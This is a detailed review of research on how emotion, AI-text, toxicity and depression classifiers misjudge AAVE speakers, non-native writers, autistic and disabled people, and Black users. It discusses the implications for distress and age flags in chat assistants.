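Detecting emotion is closer to detecting distress. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, the most detailed study of how dialect affects emotion detection, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) started with 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. They scored each tweet for "dialect density", an average over many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), such as "be" for regular actions, a missing "is", and "done" for a completed action ("she done left already"). Scores were higher in neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents (correlation 0.68), so the measure seems to track the dialect reasonably well.

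Annotators then labelled 875 of the tweets, about half of them dense in AAVE, for seven emotions. Dorn and colleagues used only the labels of three Black annotators fluent in the dialect for the AAVE-dense tweets, and labels from all 12 annotators for the rest. This avoids much of the problem with the toxicity datasets, because a model can't score well on AAVE by reproducing the mistakes of people who don't know it.

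SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of non-angry tweets in General American English and 60% of those in AAVE. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chat model from 2024, did much better overall, with an average false alarm rate for anger of 12%, but its rate was 2.8 times as high in AAVE as in General American English, or very roughly 20% versus 7%. The more accurate model therefore had a much smaller gap in percentage points, although the ratio between the groups was slightly larger.

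The models also missed emotions more often in AAVE. GPT-4o-mini missed joy four times as often as in General American English. SpanEmo missed sadness about three times as often, and the other strong models 1.3 to 1.5 times as often. The results on sadness may matter more for vulnerability inference than those on anger, since a system that misses sadness may also miss distress. Research on detecting depression across racial groups raises the same concern.

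Swearing explains part of the pattern. Labels from the models and from annotators who didn't speak AAVE depended more on features that involve profanity than AAVE speakers' labels did. One such feature is "ass" as an intensifier, as in "some random-ass bar". The feature that most influenced AAVE speakers' labels was "done" used to mark a completed action.

The AAVE-fluent annotators identified more emotion overall than outsiders did, including more anger. The main exception was disgust in AAVE tweets, which outsiders reported more often. A model that had only learned how often outsiders see anger would therefore not produce so many false alarms. More likely, the models detect anger in the wrong tweets because they treat a swear word as a sign of anger when a fluent reader would not.

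This account also suggests a weakness in the study. Two of the features in the dialect score are based on profanity, so the AAVE-dense tweets probably contain more swearing than the others, and swearing might explain some of the gap regardless of dialect. The two groups of tweets also differ in topic and author, so they were not matched pairs.

Three annotators are also very few to represent a dialect. About three quarters of the AAVE-dense tweets were labeled by two of them, and the rest by only one. The annotators agreed well on anger (kappa 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and less well on joy (0.50). The tweets are more than ten years old, and slang changes quickly.

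SpanEmo's figures are probably too high in absolute terms, because Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever the model gave it a score of at least 0.05. A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false alarms in both dialects. But the cut-off cannot explain the gap for GPT-4o-mini, which named the emotions directly. These models therefore probably misread AAVE more often, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

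Across the full set of tweets, several models also predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. This is weaker evidence of error, since nobody had labelled most of those tweets and residents of different neighbourhoods may have expressed different emotions.

### AI-text detectors

Schools and universities use AI-text detectors to find student essays written by chatbots. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from a Chinese education forum. The essays were written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-generated, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

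The explanation that Liang and colleagues proposed is perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word) and gives a probability to each word based on the words before it. If the text has N words and the model gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

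If a model assigns every word in a text a probability of 1/10, the text's perplexity is 10, as if each word were picked from ten equally likely words. If every word has a probability of 1/40, the perplexity is 40. After "the results were very", for example, "important" is likely and "momentous" is unlikely, so writing "momentous" raises the perplexity.

Chatbots tend to use likely words, which gives their writing low perplexity. Many early detectors therefore treated low perplexity as a sign of AI. But people with a smaller English vocabulary also rely on common words, so these detectors can mistake their writing for a chatbot's.

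Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by having ChatGPT change the vocabulary of the essays. When it made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average false alarm rate fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the American essays to sound like a non-native speaker's, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. The rise is hard to interpret because ChatGPT had rewritten part of those essays, so a detector that flagged them was not entirely wrong. The drop doesn't have this problem, because the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often even though ChatGPT had edited them.

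The study was small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two groups of writers also differed in more than their first language. One group was preparing for a university-level English test, the other was made up of American 13- and 14-year-olds, and they wrote about different topics.

### The replies to Liang

The strongest evidence against such bias comes from a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) describes how Jiang's team trained detectors on 10,000 essays by real GRE test takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, covering 50 writing tasks. The best detector was almost 100% accurate on essays not used in training,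 with no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

The ETS detector used perplexity as one of its measures, so using perplexity does not have to make a detector biased. The model could combine it with other features, such as grammatical errors and sentence variety, and was trained on thousands of essays by real test takers. If many of them wrote simple English, the model could learn that simple English alone is not enough to identify a chatbot.

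Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, uses the ETS result to argue against banning detectors. He notes that Liang's dataset was small and that carefully developed detectors "do not necessarily bias against non-native English speakers". Hao works at ETS and helped write the 2024 study, so he isn't neutral. But he also warns that detectors may have unequal error rates for second-language writers, and that detection is easier in standardised tests, where the tasks are fixed and the conditions controlled. The ETS result therefore shows that a fair detector is possible, but it doesn't establish that the detectors schools buy are fair.

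Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated Liang's analysis in Czech and found the opposite pattern. The average entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was 3.48 for essays by learners of Czech (a perplexity of about 32) and 3.19 for essays by native schoolchildren (about 24). In Liang's English essays, the same method gave a perplexity of about 12 for non-native writers and 20 for native ones.

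Al Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to two opposing effects. A small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but grammatical and spelling mistakes make it less predictable, because a model usually assigns a misspelt word a low probability. Czech has complicated word endings that give learners many chances to make mistakes, and in Czech the second effect was larger. None of the three types of detector they tested was consistently biased against non-native speakers of Czech.

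One of those detectors, Plagramme, is a commercial product that also works in English, so they ran it on Liang's original essays. It wrongly flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The 23% rate is much lower than the 61% average from 2023, but the gap between the two groups is still large. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with entropy on these essays, so something other than predictable wording must be responsible, but it is unclear what.

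*BAID*, by Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), who work at Superhuman, the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly, compared four open detectors on a much larger set of texts. All four were 2 to 8 percentage points less likely to recognise American school essays as human-written when the student was still learning English. The gaps for dialect were mostly larger. Desklib, the most accurate detector on the school essays, recognised only 20% of human-written AAVE tweets as human, compared with 35% of those in standard English. For two of the other detectors, the gap was 20 points or more.

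The same comparison gives some evidence that the detectors respond to style rather than race. All four recognised Black students' school essays as human-written at least as often as white students', perhaps because students generally write essays in standard English. Basu and colleagues say they tested only human-written texts. That would make every precision figure 100%, but some are lower, so the exact numbers need some caution.

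The table compares false alarm rates from the studies that give separate figures for native and non-native writers, or for learners and other students. For Desklib, the rates are the shares of human-written essays that it did not identify as human-written.

| Detector and texts | Second-language writers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven detectors, English essays (Liang and colleagues) | 61% | 5% |
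| Plagramme, the same essays (Al Ali and colleagues) | 23% | 0% |
| Plagramme, Czech essays by learners and schoolchildren (Al Ali and colleagues) | 2% | 1% |
| Desklib, American school essays (Basu and colleagues) | 23% | 15% |

The best commercial detectors now make very few false alarms. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT. They found no evidence of a higher false alarm rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. By 2025, GPTZero was flagging at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, which they interpret as a real difference in how many applicants used AI.

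In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. The researchers did not divide the pages by the writers' first language, but so few false alarms leave little room for a gap between groups. However, Pangram 4 missed about 29% of the machine-written texts in a non-English benchmark.

AI detectors can still disadvantage people writing in a second language, even when they correctly identify AI use. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of abstracts that AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%. Many people consider such editing acceptable, and second-language writers have more reason to use AI because it can translate or correct their English.

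Professional editing by humans can also change a detector's result. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers before and after a native speaker edited them. The author and content stayed the same, so this is close to a matched-pair test. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing reduced the false alarm rate of the detector MAGE from 17% to 8% but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32%.

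Across all 13 detectors, the false alarm rates on the original manuscripts ranged from 0 to 100%. Park and colleagues had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so a rate of 100% may only mean that a detector's default threshold is useless for academic writing. One of the researchers also works for the company that edited the manuscripts, and that company has a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, the results make it hard to claim that all AI detectors have the same bias.

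### Which causes carry over to vulnerability flags

Annotators' misreadings are a greater risk for distress than for age. Someone has to decide whether a message in the training data shows suicidal planning or mania, and a clinician who doesn't know the writer's dialect can misread the message, as the toxicity annotators did. For age, a company can label messages using the writers' verified dates of birth, so no annotator has to judge how old someone sounds.

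Human judgements also reach chat models through reward models, which developers often use in training to score possible replies by how likely people are to prefer them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in AAVE than for texts in standard English, and often gave the AAVE texts lower scores. This is evidence that dialect affects the training of newer models, but not that an assistant will consider an AAVE speaker vulnerable.

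Skewed training data could affect estimates of both age and distress, because classifiers often start from a language model already trained on large amounts of text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), citing Deas and colleagues, reports that AAVE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. One reason is that developers' automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove AAVE disproportionately often. A filter that mistakes dialect for abuse can therefore leave later models with fewer examples of the dialect to learn from.

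More training data can help, but the kind of data seems to matter. ETS trained its detector on essays from the test it was meant to protect, and found no bias. Dorn and colleagues also tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini with extra training on folk tales, oral histories and other community texts. Its false alarms for anger were still 2.6 times as common in AAVE, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini. A company that wants its distress classifier to work well on AAVE may therefore need examples of both distress and ordinary conversation from AAVE speakers.

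Liang's 61% figure doesn't predict how often an assistant would misjudge a non-native speaker, because perplexity has no obvious role in estimating age or distress. But a classifier can learn a similar shortcut. Children and many adults learning English use simpler words than most adults. If the training data includes few of those adult learners, a model could learn to treat simple wording as a sign of a young user, even if every age label is correct.

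Developers may not notice such a shortcut. One of the Czech detectors at first did much better on native schoolchildren's essays than on learners', which looked like bias against the learners. Al Ali and colleagues then found that the children's files contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector's accuracy on the children's essays fell from 72% to 42%, below its 52% on the learners' essays.

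Text length also matters. After Liang's study, the detection company Turnitin reported finding a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most chat messages are far shorter. Age prediction can combine evidence from weeks of use, so it may correct an early mistake, but a distress classifier may have to act on a few lines.

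GPTZero's good results also depend on a high threshold for flagging text as AI-written. Isley and colleagues note that companies usually set AI detectors to flag very little human writing, even if they miss some AI writing as a result. OpenAI's age prediction instead puts users in teen mode when it is unsure, so a gap between groups that a high threshold would have hidden could reappear.

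## Do classifiers mislabel autistic, neurodivergent and disabled people?

A classifier can misjudge disabled people because of what they mention or how they write. It may score "I am deaf" worse than "I am tall", although neither sentence is hostile or sad. It may also mistake an autistic person's blunt writing for anger, even if they never mention autism. Software that estimates vulnerability could make both mistakes. The evidence on mentions of disability is fairly strong, but there is much less evidence on disabled people's own writing and speech, and most of it concerns autism.

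### Text that mentions disability

In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, all at Google, tested Google's toxicity filter, Perspective API. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the filter scored "I am a person" at 0.08, "I am a deaf person" at 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" at 0.62. "I am a tall person" scored 0.03, so adding a description does not by itself raise the score.

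These examples are extreme, and the effects were much smaller in the larger experiment. The researchers took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for disabled people, and recorded how the score changed. Phrases that American writing guidelines recommend, such as "a blind person", raised the score by an average of 0.007, while phrases the guidelines advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. The extreme examples were short, as many chat messages are, which may explain much of the difference. One phrase makes up most of a five-word sentence but only a small part of a longer one.

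Hutchinson and colleagues also found a likely cause in a public set of online comments used to train such filters. Annotators had labelled 21% of the comments that mentioned mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Words such as "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" were also unusually common in comments about mental illness. A model can therefore learn to treat the topic as a sign of toxicity, as with the word "gay" in other training data.

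Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, extended the test to four sentiment tools, which score how positive or negative a text is, and two versions of the toxicity model Toxic-BERT. They inserted different terms into ten template sentences. Clinical terms such as "hearing loss" lowered the score from one sentiment tool, VADER, by an average of 0.25. Clinical terms did not change the score from another, TextBlob, but everyday terms such as "deaf" and "blind" lowered it by 0.21.

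Venkit and colleagues concluded that all six models were biased against disabled people, but the evidence is weaker for some than for others. Google's sentiment tool lowered its score slightly less for clinical terms (0.04) than for ordinary adjectives such as "new" and "big" (0.05). VADER gives each word on its list a fixed score, so its scores may have dropped only because "loss", "disorder" and "depression" count as negative words. That is still a problem for someone describing their own hearing loss, but a model that uses the whole sentence could avoid it.

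Mentions of disability still affect newer models, which process whole sentences. *AccessEval* (2025) compared 21 language models' answers to pairs of questions, one neutral and one that mentioned a disability, across nine types of disability. When the question mentioned a disability, the answers contained more factual errors and stereotypes and were more negative in tone.

A toxicity filter should give no weight to a user's depression, because depression isn't evidence that a person is abusive. A distress classifier can't avoid mislabeling people by ignoring disability altogether, because depression is relevant to a person's risk of a crisis. But it would be a mistake to treat a lasting fact about someone as an emergency, for example by responding to "I have depression and I need a recipe for eight people" with a helpline.

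### What chat assistants do with a disclosure

The experiment on autism and social invitations that PsyPost reported comes from *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 345,000 pieces of advice from six models. They wrote dilemmas around 12 stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted or obsessive. To check each dilemma, they tested whether the advice changed when a user claimed to have the trait or its opposite. They then compared the advice given to users who said they were autistic with that given to users who didn't mention autism.

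Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in half of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. On average, the models were about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining a social invitation after the disclosure. Most also became more likely to recommend sticking with something familiar, avoiding a confrontation or staying home instead of going on a date.

Disclosure had almost no effect in the dilemmas about low intelligence, such as whether to attempt a hard calculus problem or hand it to a co-worker. This is some evidence that assistants do not treat autism as a sign of low competence, even though disclosure made their advice about social life more protective. But all the questions were about what the user should do, so the results cannot show whether the models also simplify their explanations for autistic users.

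Stereotypes explain only part of the change. If the models had treated "I am autistic" as equivalent to "I am introverted" or "I am obsessive", the two kinds of statement should have shifted the advice in the same dilemmas. But the correlation between the shifts, averaged over the stereotypes, was only 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model. The models may also have been following a more general rule of caution. Most of the models tested were small or are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

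*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of newer models. "Neurodivergent" covers autistic people and those with ADHD or dyslexia, among others, and "neurotypical" describes everyone else. In one test, a user whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" asked how to force themselves to act more normal. When given no information about the user, two models offered tips for behaving like a neurotypical person. When given a profile of the user's preferences and four explicit instructions, both rejected the premise and suggested ways to work out what the boss meant.

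Much of the improvement in how the models structured their replies came from the profile alone, without the four instructions. The study presents this as evidence against the view that language models are broadly patronising towards neurodivergent people, but nobody asked neurodivergent people which replies they preferred. A profile that lists someone's preferences also gives a model far more information than "I am autistic", which leaves the model to fill in the details, so the two studies can both be right.

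### Text and speech from disabled people

In the largest test of autistic people's own writing, *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through an AI-text detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general forums. Posts from the autism forums tended to be shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on about 33,000 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7% of the autism forum posts and 1.2% of the general forum posts.

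Some autistic people also post in general forums, and some people who post in autism forums are not autistic. Chambers and Kelley point out that this mixing would make a real difference between the groups look smaller. But the forums also discuss different topics, which could create a difference unrelated to autistic style. Even if the gap is real, it is only about five extra false alarms per 1,000 posts, and it comes from a single old detector.

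Posts from the autism forums were about as predictable as the others, or slightly less so, so the explanation for second-language essays, that detectors flag predictable wording, doesn't seem to apply here. Descriptions of autistic language mention both repetition and clichés, which make text more predictable, and invented words and odd phrasing, which make it less so. These effects may roughly cancel out.

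Basu and colleagues compared four detectors across dialects and on school essays by students with and without disabilities. The table shows the share of human-written essays that each detector failed to recognise as human.

| Detector | Students with disabilities | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 19% | 16% |
| E5-small | 81% | 63% |
| Radar | 35% | 34% |
| ZipPy | 74% | 85% |

E5-small did much worse on essays by disabled students, while ZipPy did better on them. Averaging the four detectors' results would hide this difference. The data also put every disability into one category, so a student who uses a wheelchair is counted with one who has dyslexia, though only dyslexia is likely to affect spelling. A detector could therefore be badly biased against dyslexic students and show only a small gap in the table.

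*I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) summarises earlier research on autism, reporting that software that analyses voices for diagnosis may classify autistic speech as "atypical" or "monotonous", and that hiring software may interpret a lack of eye contact as a lack of confidence. It describes these failures without giving error rates. A voice assistant could also mistranscribe the speech of someone with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, and a distress classifier would then be classifying words the person never said.

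Findings about autism may not apply to people with other disabilities. Many Deaf people sign as their first language and write English as their second, so the research on second-language writers may be a better guide for them. Someone with ADHD may jump between topics, and someone with dyslexia may misspell simple words in an otherwise sophisticated argument. None of the results above measures how often a system mistakes autistic people, or people in any of these other groups, for children or people in crisis.

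### The double empathy problem

Non-autistic people can misread messages from autistic people, just as annotators can misread an unfamiliar dialect. Milton (2012) named this kind of failure the double empathy problem in *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, arguing against the view that autistic people have trouble in conversation because they cannot tell what others think and feel.

Milton accepted that autistic people often lack insight into non-autistic people, but argued that the reverse is equally true. The two groups have different expectations, so each finds the other hard to understand. Non-autistic people rarely notice their part in this, because they mostly talk to people like themselves and can blame the occasional failure on the autistic person. Autistic people face the problem every day, so they have more reason to learn how the majority thinks.

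Milton added that autistic people often find non-autistic people's attempts to empathise "invasive, imposing and threatening", especially when their objections go unheard. An assistant that kept offering a helpline to someone who had said they were fine could have the same effect.

Language models may also have learned the one-sided view of autism that Milton criticised. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026), language models that simulated groups of autistic and non-autistic people portrayed the autistic characters as depending on the others to accommodate them.

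The theory is disputed. In an early experiment, people passed information along chains of eight, and chains that alternated autistic and non-autistic people lost more of it than all-autistic or all-non-autistic chains. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, which repeated the experiment with 311 people, reported no difference between mixed and unmixed chains. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* said this confirmed the earlier findings. The new result does support the finding that autistic people share information as well as anyone else, but it contradicts the finding that mixed groups do worse.

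*The double empathy problem* (2024), a critical review, concludes that researchers have defined the idea poorly and confused it with other ideas. It advises against applying the idea in practice for now.

The concern about labels depends only on the narrower claim that non-autistic people sometimes misjudge autistic people's emotions, not on the whole theory. Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Do you feel me?* with 81 adults from the general population, who watched videos of people describing emotional events and continuously rated how strongly each narrator felt. The researchers calculated how closely these ratings followed the narrator's own.

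For sadness, the average correlation was 0.86 with autistic narrators and 0.91 with non-autistic ones. For happiness, it was 0.78 and 0.87. The differences for anger and fear were not significant. Participants were therefore slightly worse at following the autistic narrators' sadness, which is closer to a miss than a false alarm. But only two narrators were autistic, so the gap could reflect how those two people tell stories. The gap was not significantly smaller for participants with more autistic traits, although the theory would predict that it would be.

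Some signals may have opposite meanings for autistic and non-autistic people. According to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, non-autistic pairs get on better when they make more eye contact and give more small signals of listening, such as "mm-hm". Autistic pairs get on better when they do less of both. A model trained only on non-autistic pairs would misclassify a comfortable autistic conversation as awkward. Typed messages have no eye contact, but a model could make a similar mistake about friendly openings or thanks.

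### Better labels

Having writers label their own messages would avoid some of these misunderstandings. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) note in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* that tests of emotion classifiers usually rely on outside annotators, which can hide systematic errors. They instead used more than a million posts labelled by their writers. A company could do something similar for distress by asking a sample of consenting users how they felt, although people in crisis may be the least likely to answer.

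Hiring autistic annotators could also help, but they won't always agree. For *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026), two autistic adults judged whether 100 Reddit sentences were prejudiced against autistic people and disagreed on 52. Prejudice is partly a matter of opinion, so autistic annotators might agree more about distress. Still, a company that treats one autistic annotator's labels as the autistic view will end up with many labels that another autistic person would dispute.

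Training may also improve the judgements of non-autistic annotators. In *NeuroWise*, Tang, Mo and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 30 participants an AI coach that explained what an autistic conversation partner might be experiencing. After difficult conversations, participants with the coach became less likely to blame the partner's "deficits", while those without it became more likely to. The study was small and did not involve labelling, but similar explanations would be easy to add to annotators' instructions.

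### A worked example

Clinical descriptions of autism, as Chambers and Kelley note, include language that is formal, rigid, repetitive or pedantic. *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* adds that autistic people may communicate more directly and literally, which others may find rude. Many autistic people don't write like this, but suppose that a 34-year-old autistic man does. He has asked an assistant about buses and received general advice on planning a journey. He replies with this invented message:

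> You did not answer. I asked what time the last bus is. I can't do this if the time changes every day. Do not tell me it will be fine. What time is the last bus. What time is the last bus on Sunday.

A distress classifier could react to "I can't do this", the repeated question and the rejection of reassurance. Read literally, the man's words mean that he can't plan his journey without knowing the time, which reassurance doesn't tell him. The classifier might be partly right, because many autistic people find unexpected changes stressful and he sounds annoyed. But nothing in the message suggests that he is in danger.

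An age classifier that relied on style could mistake short sentences, simple words and missing question marks for signs of a child. OpenAI's age prediction probably relies mostly on behaviour, so it might not make this mistake.

An assistant could also take the repetition as a sign that he didn't understand the answer, when the answer had left out what he asked for. If it responds with a simpler explanation and more reassurance, he will probably ask again, which will raise all three scores further. Telling him the time of the last bus would stop him from having to ask again and show that he had meant exactly what he wrote.

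### Raised risk

Assistants should not ignore signs of distress in autistic people. *The Joy and the Pain of Being Alone* links the exclusion and bullying that many experience to greater distress and loneliness. *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* reports that stigma and camouflaging (hiding autistic traits to fit in) are associated with anxiety, depression and suicidality.

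Services staffed by people often fail to notice when autistic people need help. Cheang and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which many autistic adults said that mental-health services had turned them away because they seemed to be coping. Many also said that professionals didn't understand how they express their feelings. *Neurodiversity as an epistemic stress test for psychotherapy and health care* suggests this may be because services expect people in need to show warmth, speak easily and be visibly open to help.

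Some autistic people already use AI for this kind of support. *I use ChatGPT to humanize my words* (2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who identified as autistic and found that they used ChatGPT to manage their emotions, among other things. In the interviews by Wohn and colleagues, some participants found the more cautious advice affirming, while others worried that it would discourage vulnerable people from meeting their social needs.

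A system can take the higher risk into account without overreacting to autistic style, but it has to adjust two numbers. One is the base rate. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common a cue is among people in danger as among people who are not. They combine as follows:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 0.15% of all users are in danger, and that insistent, repetitive messages are 15 times as common among them as among everyone else. Someone who sends such a message then has about a 2.2% chance of being in danger, just above the 2% threshold from the earlier example. Now suppose that autistic users are three times as likely to be in danger, a base rate of 0.45%, but that many of them also write this way when they are calm. Such messages are therefore only 1.5 times as common among autistic users in danger as among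 other autistic users. The correct estimate for an autistic user who sends one is about 0.7%, well below the threshold despite the higher base rate.

If the man with the bus question has told the assistant that he is autistic, a poorly designed system could become less accurate and leave him worse off than if he had said nothing. It might raise the base rate to 0.45% but keep the likelihood ratio of 15, which would give an estimate of about 6.3%. All of these numbers are invented, and with a high enough base rate the flag would be justified even after both corrections.

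Without reliable numbers for autistic users, the assistant could answer the question about the bus and then ask him directly whether he is all right, which suits someone who communicates literally.

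## Does distress go unnoticed in some groups?

A classifier can miss distress more often in one group than in another. Studies of unequal error in language software have mostly measured false alarms instead, such as harmless tweets that a filter labels abusive. The best evidence on missed distress comes from research on depression, which is more common than a suicidal crisis and easier to measure with a questionnaire.

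### Depression in Facebook posts

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, compared the Facebook posts of 434 Black and 434 White Americans, matched by age and gender. All of them completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey of depression symptoms. The two groups had written similar amounts, with medians of about 12,600 words for Black users and 14,300 for White users.

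The researchers then trained models to predict people's survey scores from their posts. They trained some models only on White users' posts and others only on Black users' posts, and tested each on both groups. They tried two kinds of input: counts of words, phrases and topics, and numerical representations of the text from BERT, a 2018 language model. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

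| Training data and input | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users, word and topic counts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users, word and topic counts | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| White users, BERT | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Black users, BERT | 0.16 | 0.06 |

No model worked well for Black users. Training on Black users' posts didn't help, so a shortage of Black people in the training data can't be the whole explanation. Sunny Rai said the team re-ran the experiment many times because they thought they were doing something wrong (Gupta, *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*).

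Even a correlation of 0.39 would be a poor basis for flagging people. Suppose a service tries to find the most depressed 20% of each group by flagging the 20% with the highest predicted scores, and that all the scores follow bell curves. With a correlation of 0.39, it would find about 38% of them. With a correlation of 0.13, it would find about 25%, not much better than the 20% it would find by flagging people at random. The lower correlation would also lead it to wrongly flag more of the others, 19% compared with 16%.

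### First-person pronouns

Psychologists have long linked depression to frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". The usual explanation is that depressed people dwell on their own negative thoughts and feelings. Rai and colleagues found the same link across all 868 participants, but when they separated participants by race, it held only for White participants.

Pronouns can be a style cue. "Slept badly again, keep thinking about the interview" and "I slept badly again, I keep thinking about my interview" have the same content, but only the second contains first-person pronouns. Black users in the study used "I" more than White users overall, but they didn't use it more when they were more depressed. The researchers suggest culture as one explanation, since psychologists have described European Americans' sense of self as independent and Black Americans' as a mix of independence and connection to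 others.

The pronoun result suggests that a model could raise false alarms as well as miss cases. A model that had learned from White users to associate "I" with depression would give higher scores to many Black users who were not depressed, without getting better at finding those who were. It is unclear whether the models in the study did this, because they combined thousands of features and the researchers reported correlations, not error rates. A weak correlation within a group shows that a model ranks its members badly, but not whether the group's scores are too high or too low overall.

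Five of the 23 topics that expressed negative emotion also tracked depression only among White users. They included words about worthlessness and not belonging. One topic contained "i'ma", "mess" and "wreck". In "i'ma mess", "i'ma" is "I'm a" without the space, but in AAVE it can also mean "I'm going to", as in "i'ma call you later". A model that only counts words counts both as the same word. This may have weakened that topic's link to depression, but the study compared races rather than dialects.

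### The published dispute

Rai and colleagues offered two explanations for the poor predictions. Depression may not show in Black people's language, or it may show in ways the researchers did not measure, such as other kinds of words, tone of voice or speed of speech.

De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the problem may be the use of Facebook posts, which are public, because many adults still consider it taboo to disclose a mental illness. Black people's depression can also be connected with experiences of racism, which gives them another reason to discuss it only in private. De Freitas added that posts provide little context and that newer models, trained on far more varied text than BERT, might interpret Black users' language better.

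Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, pointed out that Rai and colleagues had used BERT's representations without retraining BERT for the task, which usually gives worse results. Wang also noted that the models trained on Black users did better on White users than on Black users, although models normally do best on the kind of data they were trained on. Wang considered this a reason to doubt the results, especially because key details of the experiment were missing.

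The odd result may be partly chance. With 434 people in each test group, correlations of 0.20 and 0.13 are too close to distinguish reliably, but the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is too large to attribute to chance. De Freitas's explanation would also account for the odd result. If Black users mostly hide their distress on Facebook, any model will find little sign of it in their posts, and whatever it learns from them may work better on people who hide less.

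A better model would help only if the posts contain signs of distress that BERT did not detect. Running a newer model on the same posts would test Wang's argument. Testing De Freitas's argument requires private conversations. Rai told Gupta that the finding needs to be replicated outside public spaces.

The questionnaire is another possible source of error. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Gupta that such surveys may measure depression poorly in some groups, such as Black men. Inaccurate survey scores would lower the correlation even if a model interpreted every post correctly. However, Rai and colleagues cite research in their supplement finding that the PHQ-9 works similarly across racial groups. In addition, about three quarters of their participants were women, so a problem specific to Black men could explain only part of the result.

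### Private conversations with an assistant

De Freitas's argument matters for AI assistants because chatting with one is more like texting a friend than posting on Facebook. The conversation is private and often longer, and people tend to see chatbots as less judgemental. An assistant might therefore detect distress in Black users' chats that the same model could not detect in their posts. If so, the gap in a distress classifier for chats would be smaller than the gap in Rai's study.

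This advantage depends on people believing the chat is private. If one group has more reason to fear an alert or a staff review, its members may hide more of their distress. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* notes that text analysis cannot detect suicidal thoughts in teenagers who type nothing about them.

People may also mention distress only indirectly. De Freitas and colleagues earlier found that many apps responded more appropriately to "I want to cut myself" than to "I just want to suffer". *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that models handled explicit suicidal content but struggled with implicit expressions, although an explicit warning made them more sensitive. If a group tends to talk about distress indirectly, models could therefore miss its distress more often, even in private.

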